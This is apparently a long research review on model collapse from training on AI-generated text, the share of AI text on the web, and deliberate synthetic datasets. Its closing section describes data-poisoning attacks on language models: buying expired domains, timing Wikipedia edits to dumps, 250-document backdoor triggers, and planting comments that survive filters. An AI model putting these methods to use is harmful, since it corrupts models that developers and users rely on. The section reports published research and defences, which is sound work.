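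The improvement under accumulation probably comes from extra training. By generation 4, the accumulating model trains on four times as much text and for correspondingly more steps. TinyStories is also an odd substitute for human writing, because OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated it. Its stories are for kindergarten children and have a small vocabulary and little factual content, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare words or obscure facts.

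The team repeated the comparison on a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight generations, the test loss stayed roughly constant with accumulation. With replacement, it jumped at the first synthetic generation and barely rose after that. A variational autoencoder trained on photographs of celebrities' faces produced nearly the same face every time with replacement. Accumulation preserved much more variety, but the test loss still rose slowly.

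### When old and new data compete for space

Developers cannot train on everything ever published, so accumulation without limit is also unrealistic. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), several of whom were on the team behind the accumulation result, tested a version in which real and synthetic data accumulate but each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the total. They ran the test by fitting bell curves, by using a simple method to smooth data into a distribution, and by fine-tuning language models. In all three settings, replacement led to collapse, and training on all the accumulated data kept the models stable. With the fixed-size sample, test loss worsened gradually.

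The single-number example shows where the extra error comes from. If each generation contributes an equal batch, only a tenth of the pile is original after ten generations, so original data makes up only about a tenth of a random sample from it. Each model also trains on a different random sample, which adds a sampling error that accumulation alone would have averaged away. In the same units as before, the tenth model's error is about 2.6, and the error eventually levels off near 2.9. In this simple case, the error under a fixed budget is almost twice that under unlimited accumulation, but it does not grow without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had yet proved a general result for this regime.

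A developer who can identify the original data could give it priority when sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest setting real data aside while the web still holds plenty of it, and point out that the leading companies have already collected it.

### How much fresh real data a model needs

People keep writing, so a realistic loop also receives new human data. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) studies a loop in which each round adds new real data and the latest model's synthetic data to everything collected so far. Wang, Niu and Li prove that the model converges on the true distribution as long as each round contains a constant share of real data, α. The speed of convergence depends on α and on the model's baseline rate *p*, which describes how fast its error would shrink with purely real data. For a simple average, *p* is 1/2,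 so quadrupling the data halves the error.

The error after *t* rounds is at most proportional to *t* raised to the power −α or −*p*, whichever shrinks more slowly, where α is the real share of the data. The synthetic data does not slow this guaranteed rate if α is larger than *p*, but if α is smaller, the rate falls to *t* raised to the power −α.

The exponent α arises because new real data dilutes old errors. Suppose each model reproduces the pile of data exactly, including its errors. In round *t*, new data makes up 1/*t* of the pile. The synthetic part has the same error as the existing pile, so it leaves the error unchanged. The real part, a share α of the new data, has no error, so it reduces the pile's error by a fraction α/*t*. With 10% real data, round 10 removes 1% of the error and round 100 removes 0.1%. Over many rounds, these reductions make the error shrink like *t* to the power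 −α.

For a model with a baseline rate of 1/2, the guarantee means that halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds if just over half of each round's data is real, 16 times as many if a quarter is real, and 1,024 times as many if a tenth is real. Convergence with a small real share is guaranteed in theory but could be too slow to notice. The guarantee is an upper bound on the error, so a particular model may do better.

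Wang and colleagues also tested the idea by repeatedly fine-tuning a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. With no real data, the variety of the model's output fell almost to zero within 50 rounds and its perplexity on real text kept worsening. With 10% real data, variety held up and perplexity kept improving. A diffusion model for handwritten digits also improved over 300 rounds whenever some of its training data was real.

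The theory does not cover the loss that developers normally minimise when training language models, and Wang and colleagues leave that extension to future work. In both neural-network experiments, they also carried the parameters over from one round to the next, so a model could retain what it had learned from earlier real data. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised an earlier stability proof for assuming the same procedure, because to their knowledge no leading model had been trained that way.

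These findings seem to contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, in which 1% synthetic data was enough to stop further improvement. The main difference is the source of the synthetic data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic data's flaws stay the same however much data the developer adds. In Wang and colleagues' loop, the generator improves as real data comes in, so each new synthetic batch is less flawed than the last. The web probably contains both kinds of synthetic data, since some publishers will keep using cheap, outdated models after better ones appear.

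Fresh human data can also be skewed. Wang and colleagues show that if the real data always has the same bias, the loop converges on the biased distribution instead of the true one. If developers gradually correct the bias, the model can recover, but how quickly they correct it limits how quickly the model recovers. A cleaning rule that always discards pages of mathematics would therefore leave a permanent gap, however much human writing the developer adds.

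### One real data point in every round

A result published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026 seems to reduce the amount of real data required to almost nothing. In the preprint, *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, which are classes of distributions that a short list of averages describes completely. Examples are the bell curve, the coin flip and the Poisson distribution, which is used for counts such as letters received in a day. The three found that adding one real data point in each round of retraining can prevent collapse, even if the rest of the training data is synthetic and its amount grows without limit.

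In the Poisson case, the model has one parameter, the average count. Without new real data, the estimated average wanders at random until eventually every count in a synthetic batch is zero. The next estimate is therefore zero, and every later model produces only zeros. If each round includes one real observation, one of those observations will eventually be above zero, and the estimate will rise again.

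The estimate does not settle on the right answer, though. Jangjoo and colleagues derive its long-run distribution, which is centred on the true average with a variance of that average divided by twice the number of real observations per round. If the true average is 4 letters a day and each round contains one real observation, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.4, the same precision as an estimate from just two real observations. The amount of synthetic data does not affect this distribution, only how long the estimate takes to reach it, which is a number of rounds comparable to the number of synthetic examples.

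Estimates are much less accurate for rare events. Suppose an event occurs on average 0.01 times per observation. By the same formula, if a model gets one real observation per round, its estimate would be below a tenth of the true value about 89% of the time. Keeping the typical error to around 10% would take about 5,000 real observations per round, in which the event would occur about 50 times. One real observation per round prevents the model from getting permanently stuck, but estimating rare events accurately still takes a lot of real data.

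The publicity went further than the paper. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that one outside data point was enough to "prevent this in all cases". Roudi told Live Science, in *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, that engineers building the next ChatGPT could use the findings. In the preprint, Jangjoo and colleagues write that whether and how much outside data helps depends on the model and the source of the data. They also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and so operate in a very different regime.

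According to King's College London, the team also found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and plans to test larger models next. In an article also titled *Lost in Retraining*, written for the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, where Marsili works, Foffano likewise notes that the models differ from realistic neural networks. The result shows that a tiny share of real data can change the long-run outcome in principle, but it does not establish how much a language model would need to avoid degradation.

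### Larger synthetic sets

A developer with no new real data can still slow the damage by generating more synthetic data for each new model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats repeated training on synthetic data as a random walk in which each model takes a step away from its predecessor, and larger training sets make the steps smaller. In the paper's simplest example, the original model trains on *n* examples and the synthetic set doubles at every generation. The total squared error then never exceeds 2/*n*, twice the first model's error, no matter how many generations follow. But after 20 generations, the developer needs about a million times as much data as at the start.

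Slower growth also works as long as it is faster than linear, as in Ott's analysis of the bell curve. With linear growth, shown in the middle column of the earlier table, the error still rises without limit. The data must grow faster still if each model errs in a consistent direction. In an example from Xu and colleagues, such a bias means the data must grow faster than the square of the generation number.

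Accumulation does not work for every kind of model either. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) construct families of distributions for which a model fits real data very well, but adding one synthetic batch of the same size and refitting causes collapse with a fixed probability. These families are artificial, and the paper also gives conditions under which accumulation is safe, but the construction shows that a good first model is not enough on its own to prevent collapse.

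### Checking synthetic examples

Another remedy is to test each synthetic example and discard the bad ones. A program can run generated code, a proof checker can verify a proof, and a person or a better model can review an answer. Wang and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues with showing that sufficiently effective verification can mitigate collapse. The verifier adds information that the generating model lacks, as fresh real data does.

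Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are right, and that a verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The verifier keeps 78 of every 100 answers, of which 2 are wrong, so the next model trains on data with an error rate under 3% instead of 20%.

Even a perfect verifier can reduce the share of rare cases in the data. Suppose 10% of the questions are unusual, and the model answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly but only 20% of unusual ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier keeps 81 on ordinary questions and 2 on unusual ones. Every remaining answer is correct, but the unusual questions now make up 2.4% of the data instead of 10%. A developer would have to restore their share, for example by generating extra answers to those questions. Verification also works best for mathematics and code, where a machine can check the answer, and much less well for a historical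 essay or a description of a minor painter.

### The cost of a bounded loss

Critics can accept all these proofs and still object that the models get worse, even if only by a bounded amount. In the accumulation example, the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first and has an error 55% larger. If all ten batches had been real, its error would have been a tenth of the first model's, so the accumulating model has more than 15 times the error it could have had. Companies pay for ever larger training runs to get that improvement, and a stable test loss would be a serious disappointment to them.

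Average test loss can also stay nearly constant while rare content becomes scarcer in the training data. Accumulation offers some protection because the original examples stay in the dataset. If models sample faithfully, a rare word keeps its original share on average, with random fluctuations, whereas under replacement a word that occurred only once would probably soon disappear. But if developers generate text at a low temperature and the synthetic batches omit the word altogether, its share after ten generations is a tenth of what it was. With a fixed budget, a training sample the size of the original batch would then have about a 90% chance of missing a word that occurred once in that batch.

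Gerstgrasser and colleagues' pictures of faces show something similar. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. The model could still reproduce glasses and hats accurately when given a real photograph containing them. The team suspects that such details came to occupy a smaller part of the model's internal codes, so random generation rarely reached them. The next generation learns only from what the model actually generates, not from everything it can reproduce.

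Image models can also begin to copy their training data. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained diffusion models on up to 32,768 small photographs and then on their own output. The early models produced new images, but after several generations the models could only reproduce images from their training sets. The average distance between a generated image and its nearest training image fell almost exponentially, and faster for smaller datasets.

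Shi and colleagues found that this shift closely tracked the entropy of the training images, which fell as the images clustered together. They accept Schaeffer and colleagues' point that the overall variance shrinks too slowly to matter in practice, but report that visual quality and diversity deteriorate quickly. Most of their experiments replaced earlier data rather than adding to it, though they report the same shift when data accumulate. Choosing training images that were further apart slowed the decline and improved quality. This method needs no outside verifier, but it is limited to images the developer already has.

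Schaeffer and colleagues concede much of this. They expect no catastrophic rise in average loss, but they do expect models to lose real tail data, and say it is unclear how much or how quickly. They also know of no work that connects the definitions of collapse based on variety or the tail to the way data accumulate. Researchers could test for tail loss by running the accumulation and fixed-budget loops on varied human text, generating at the settings companies use, and measuring the loss separately for common, uncommon and very rare material. If the loss on very rare material stayed close to that of a model trained only on human text, critics would have little left to object to. If it rose while the average loss held steady, that would suggest recursive training harms the tail even when the old data is kept.

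## Whether models are degrading outside the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers know how much of the training data is synthetic and how much human data remains. AI companies rarely disclose either figure, so the evidence from outside the laboratory is indirect. Most of it comes from counts of AI text on the web and from the test scores of finished models.

### How much of the web is AI-written

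The most careful count of AI-written web pages comes from the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Pew drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from January 2021 to July 2026, and ran the text through Open Pangram, a publicly downloadable AI detector. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, 35% did.

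The 10% figure covers everything on the web, much of it older than ChatGPT, while the 35% figure covers recent additions. The 35% figure is less certain because, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random subset. If the dated pages were typical, the two figures would imply that about a quarter of the pages in the crawl are newer than ChatGPT. The methodology also cites *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal and colleagues, 2026), which used the Internet Archive and a different method and also found AI text on 35% of newly published websites.

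Open Pangram gives each page a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the Pew team counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished can therefore count. In the 2021 and 2022 samples, the detector flagged about 1% of pages, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. Subtracting those errors lowers the 2026 figures only slightly, to about 9% and 34%.

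The team also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, largely because most pages are plainly human and any two detectors would agree on them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. Two detectors would produce those numbers if each flagged about 5.5 pages in 100 and 3.5 of those were the same pages. Roughly a third of the pages flagged by one detector would then pass the other. The mistakes largely cancel in a count, so a detector too unreliable to judge one page can still track a trend. The comparison is not fully independent, though, because the same company made both detectors and the Pew team chose the 0.2 threshold to bring the free one into line with the commercial one. If both miss text that someone has reworded to sound human, the true share of AI text is higher.

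AI text is also spread very unevenly across the web. In the first half of 2026 the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, no more than its error rate. Vu and colleagues cite a study that put the share as high as 40% on popular sites such as Quora.

*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports a far higher figure. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, ran its own detector on 900,000 English pages that its crawler first found in April 2025, taking one page from each domain. The detector classed 2.5% of the pages as purely AI, 25.8% as purely human and 71.7% as a mixture. The 74% in the title includes every page on which the detector found any AI text.

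Law reports that 26% of the mixed pages contain 11–40% AI text, 21% contain 41–70% and 16% contain 71–99%. The detector attributed a tenth of the text or less to AI on the remaining 38% or so, which make up 27% of all pages. A few flagged sentences on a human page may be noise, and Law concedes that detectors struggle with partly AI-written text, which makes up most of the sample. Law gives no error rate and no results for pages older than ChatGPT. If only pages with more than 40% AI text count, the share of pages with AI content drops to about 28%, close to Pew's figure for recent pages.

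A third count, by the marketing firm Graphite, suggests that growth has slowed. Its analysis of 65,000 web addresses, covered in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), found that AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones in November 2024 and that the two have stayed about level since. A Europol report from 2022 had estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The choice of detector affects this count too. When Graphite switched from one detector to the average of three, its estimate of the AI share fell by a mean of 3.3 percentage points, according to a note on Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*. A plateau among new articles is compatible with the steady rise in Pew's samples, because new pages take years to change the overall mix.

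The effect on training depends on the share of AI-generated text in the whole dataset, which developers build from many crawls. The Olmo 3 team pooled 104. A simple average of Pew's half-yearly figures for .com pages since 2021 is about 3.5%, including false positives. Removing duplicates would raise that share, because old pages recur from crawl to crawl and would lose their extra copies. Quality filters could raise or lower it.

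These numbers can support either side of the dispute. They are already above the 1% synthetic share that was enough to stop further improvement in *Strong Model Collapse*. But about 65% of recent pages are still human-written, and in the loop that Wang and colleagues analysed, any share of real data above half is enough to keep a simple average improving as fast as it would on real data alone.

### What OpenAI's loss record shows

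If AI text on this scale were ruining models, their test loss should be getting worse. Companies seldom publish that number, but OpenAI did in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, plots the log-perplexity (another name for test loss) of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The test text is code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to solve open mathematical problems about 0.76. From the first of these models to the last, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

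Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation. Other companies have since released figures, including Anthropic, whose curve also falls over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

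These curves rule out a catastrophic rise in loss at two leading companies, which was the most dramatic prediction. At OpenAI, loss fell fastest in the year when AI text was most common on the web. The curves provide much less evidence about subtler damage, partly because the test measures how well models predict one company's code. Code is highly regular, and this codebase contains almost nothing about minor painters or medieval trade, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of obscure subjects and still predict the code better every year. If AI tools wrote some of the test code, a model trained on similar output would also predict it more easily, which would inflate the score.

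The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists some technical doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published scores may not correct for that. The set of held-out code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

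Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much synthetic data these models trained on, or how they would have scored without it. Suppose contamination added 0.02 to a model's loss. At the recent rate of progress, other improvements would make up for that in about seven weeks, and the published curve would barely show it. At the earlier rate, making up for it would have taken almost a year. The long flat stretch after GPT-4 could therefore be a sign of contamination, but a simpler explanation is that companies were putting their effort elsewhere. Mowshowitz reads the curve as evidence that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, in particular from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

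Kaplan's comparison of loss with a capability score supports this reading. The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the figures for OpenAI's models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
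| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The three models with nearly identical loss differ by 22 points in capability, and the one with the lowest loss ranks third. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, which roughly coincides with the growing use of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model learns from its own output, as in the collapse experiments, but the grader adds outside information at every step. The method's success is evidence that checked output can improve a model, but it is little evidence about the effect of unchecked text that a crawler picks up.

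### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers also add synthetic data deliberately. The most common method is *rephrasing*, in which a model rewrites existing web pages, for example by turning a rambling forum thread into a clear explanation, and the developer trains on the result. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias and several European universities, reviews this work and credits Maini and colleagues with showing in 2024 that models memorise facts better from good rewrites than from repeated copies of the same text. Later work found that, for a fixed computing budget, using a model with more than about 3 billion parameters to do the rewriting brings little benefit. MiniMax, NVIDIA and the Chinese team behind the Kimi models have all used some form of rephrasing in recent releases.

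A few developers have gone further and generated nearly the whole training set. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, was trained mainly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. But its data followed a single template, textbook writing, which produces text that is all similar on the surface, and later Phi models were again trained on some curated web pages.

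The Pleias team built its own dataset, SYNTH, to try to avoid that problem. The team started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from lists of vital articles that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and added some pages from Wikibooks. It produced almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages from about 80 million tokens of this seed text.

The main part of the pipeline has two steps. A first model reads a seed passage and writes a question about it, following randomly drawn instructions that set the question's type, difficulty, language and style, the sort of person asking, and whether the right response is an answer or a refusal. The team had tried prompting one large model with a rotating set of instructions, but the questions came out too similar. A second model receives the question, the passage and the most closely related other passage, and writes an answer with its reasoning. The procedure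 runs 100 times on each passage. In a fifth of the examples, the correct response is to refuse, correct the question or hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

If a chatbot writes a blog post about Hernando Cortés without a source and a crawler saves it, the post's errors enter the next model's training data, and any facts the chatbot has lost are missing. A SYNTH example about Cortés is generated from a human-written passage, so it can include facts that the generating model never learned or has lost. The developer also knows which passage each example came from and can reuse it. In the terms of the collapse experiments, every round goes back to the original human data. The generator can still misinterpret a passage, but another round of generation from the same passages would not start from that error.

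The team tested the data by training three otherwise identical models of about 600 million parameters, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia, and one on a large set of educational PDF documents. The Wikipedia and PDF models couldn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the team gave them extra training on conversations and exam questions. Even then, the SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. On MMLU, an exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, the other two scored 24.0% and 25.6%, when guessing would give 25%.

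This is good evidence that grounded synthetic data can teach a small model more per token than raw documents do, but weaker evidence about the web as a whole, since neither of the rival datasets was a general crawl. The SYNTH model trailed Qwen3-0.6B, an Alibaba model of similar size that trained on far more text, by 4.7 points on multiple-choice tests and by 0.7 on open-ended ones. It lagged substantially on benchmarks that reward broad web knowledge, such as the science questions in ARC-Challenge, and the paper attributes this to the limited set of seeds. That explanation is plausible because SYNTH covers less than 1% of English Wikipedia's seven million or so articles, and some 40,000 of the articles it does cover contribute only their introduction. Seed passages on obscure topics get as much repetition as those on famous ones, but material outside the seeds gets none.

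Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models wrote much of SYNTH after learning from an unnamed frontier model, and all of these models learned from vast amounts of human text. SYNTH is one generation away from that text, and nobody has yet shown that a model trained on SYNTH could generate a successor dataset.

### Models that learn from one another

Companies also train on one another's output. Vu and colleagues model this with several developers who each keep some private data, share some public data, and add a batch of new web data at every update. Each batch is equal parts output from each developer's model.

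In a simplified version, two developers estimate the same number from their own data, with independent random errors. Each update gives half the weight to the developer's original data and half to the average of both models. The first developer's error settles at three quarters of its original error plus a quarter of the other's. Because the two errors partly cancel, the expected squared error falls by 37.5%, even though neither developer has seen the other's data. The update also halves the distance between the two models. This improves both models if the distance was error, but if it was a real difference, for example because one company's data came mostly from Brazil and the other's from Japan, each loses half of what made it distinctive. Vu and colleagues find both effects in theory and in experiments on language models.

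The web's style shows signs of narrowing in the same way. Bestvater and colleagues tracked habits typical of AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and constructions like "it's not just this, it's that" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Words such as "pivotal" and "tapestry" more than doubled in frequency, though they have become slightly less common since late 2025. The study chose these few habits because AI models overuse them, and they could spread while writing as a whole stayed varied. Dolezal and colleagues looked more broadly and found no statistically significant evidence that AI text had made the web less accurate or less varied in style, though they did find signs that its tone had become more positive. They studied text on the web, so their result isn't direct evidence of whether the models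 that train on it are losing range.

### The first-mover prediction

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues suggested that recursive training would give a first-mover advantage to companies that had scraped the web before it filled with AI text, because latecomers could never collect an equally clean dataset.

For older text this has not held up well, because Common Crawl's free archive goes back to 2008 and latecomers have learned to process it better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and published model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. A newcomer with the public data of 2025 was therefore far better off than a pioneer with the public data of 2019. Patel and Han warn that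 careful data selection may matter less for large models, and they did not test synthetic data. They add that if synthetic data turns out to help little, the main source of progress in pretraining could stall, though they have no particular reason to expect this.

Microsoft's recent MAI-2 gives another hint. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that its base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft has an enormous budget and is an old partner of OpenAI, so its success doesn't show that a small company could do the same.

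Holding old data is an advantage, but much of that advantage comes from access. Many site owners now block AI crawlers, as *It's All Training* notes, so a company that copied those sites earlier may have text that a newcomer can't get. The prediction could still come true for recent knowledge. An archive from 2021 can't teach a model about an election in 2025. For that, a developer needs new human writing, which is getting harder to pick out, though companies with many users have private sources of it.

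### What would settle the question

Counting AI pages more accurately would not be enough, because the same number of pages is harmless in one theory and harmful in another. A useful experiment would start with crawls from before ChatGPT, which need no AI detector. Researchers would use current commercial models to write new web pages, as publishers do, and mix these into the human text at 1%, 10% and 35% of the total. They would then train the same model on the human text alone and on each mixture, at several dataset sizes.

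The size of the dataset matters because the floor on loss that *Strong Model Collapse* predicts appears only when there is enough data for other errors to have shrunk. The test text should be human writing that no crawler has collected, such as newly digitised letters or local newspapers, and the researchers should report the loss separately for common and rare material. If, at every dataset size, models trained on the mixtures do as well on rare material as models trained on human text, developers have little to fear from scraping. If the gap widens as the dataset grows, scraping is doing harm that the falling loss curves at OpenAI and Anthropic don't show.

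A company could provide part of the answer sooner by also publishing each model's loss on recent human prose and the share of its training data that is synthetic.

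## How outsiders can poison public datasets

To sabotage a model through public data, an outsider has to get bad data into a training set, and that data has to change how the trained model behaves. Researchers have done each step in experiments, though mostly separately and on small models. There is much less evidence that anyone has done both against a commercial model.

### Links whose content changes

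*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker could poison a dataset without guessing which pages a crawler will visit. Image datasets such as LAION-400M contain links and captions but no pictures, so a developer may download the pictures months or years after the maintainer compiled the list. In between, some website owners let their domain names expire, and anyone can then register them. A new owner can put different pictures at the old addresses, while the captions stay the same. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the downloader see different content.

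The team checked which domains had expired by August 2022 and looked up their prices in July 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, another large image list. That is roughly 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000 in total.

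The attack matters only if people still download the lists. The team bought several expired domains for each dataset, returned an error message to every request, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The team then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, choosing ones whose captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 altogether. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the team's intended wrong label 60% of the time. In a second test, the team made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

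After the team warned the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a digital fingerprint of each image. The team also gave the most popular download tool an option to check these fingerprints. COYO-700M was not among the six, and three large datasets released after the paper did not include fingerprints either.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but developers train on periodic dumps, not on the live site. At the time of the study, dumps of the English Wikipedia started on known dates and went through the articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could estimate when a given article would be copied. A malicious edit made shortly before then would stay in that dump permanently, even if a volunteer soon removed it from the live page.

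Carlini and colleagues could predict when most Wikipedia articles would be copied into a dump to within about half an hour. They also found that about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they checked. They made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive addresses would keep a real attacker well below these figures. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness. The team suggested that Wikimedia could randomise the order of articles, or delay each dump long enough to apply volunteers' corrections.

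Poisoning 6.5% of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles would affect about 455,000 documents. In the Olmo 3 training mix, where Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of the tokens, 6.5% of that share is less than 0.003% of all tokens. Recent work suggests that the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their percentage of the training data, so the attack may not be negligible.

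### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Researchers used to describe attacks by their poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed a rate of 0.1% in 2024. Measuring attacks this way made large models look safe, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents to compromise larger models. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text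 as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. This planted a harmless behaviour, in which the model wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly garbled text.

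The table below compares this result with the old assumption, using the team's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document. The last row is an extrapolation, since the team tested nothing near that size.

| Training run | Clean tokens | Documents needed at a 0.1% rate | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 13-billion-parameter model | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
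| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 8.9 million | 0.0000028% |

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the dataset, the attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, while the number of pages on which an attacker could plant something increases. In that case, developers can't conclude that poisoning is impractical just because nobody could control 0.1% of the web.

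Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from extra clean text and keep the number of poisoned documents needed constant. The choice of trigger probably also matters. If a phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, those documents are the model's only evidence about what follows it, however much other text is in the training data. A false claim about a well-known subject would be diluted, because thousands of accurate pages would contradict it and a larger crawl would contain more of them.

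The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they tested a more harmful behaviour. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

### What survives crawling and filtering

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, but a real attacker's text would first have to get through the crawl and the filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much would get through if an attacker left comments on other people's websites. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. Working only with saved copies of the pages, they replaced the real comments with short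 question-and-answer passages, then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used for Olmo 3.

| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filtering rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

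Removing duplicates made no difference. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl contains more documents than Wikipedia contributes to the Olmo 3 data, though an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows comments to reach that figure. To get 250 poisoned pages into the final set, an attacker would need to go through about 190,000 random pages, of which about 6,500 would have comment sections.

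That calculation favours the attacker because the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At those lengths, 250 comments contain about a thirtieth as much text as 250 documents, and nobody has shown that they would plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues also expect defences against automated posting to block some comments, though they could not see those defences in saved pages. They tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use others.

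Advertisements did not work as a way to poison Common Crawl, because it saves a page before its scripts run, when the advertising slots are still empty. Software fills these slots automatically on many websites, so an attacker could pay to place text on thousands of pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this text never reached the extracted plain text.

Graf and colleagues found that rephrasing web pages before training removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. Against this defense, an attacker who wants to spread a plausible opinion has a better chance than one who wants to break the model.

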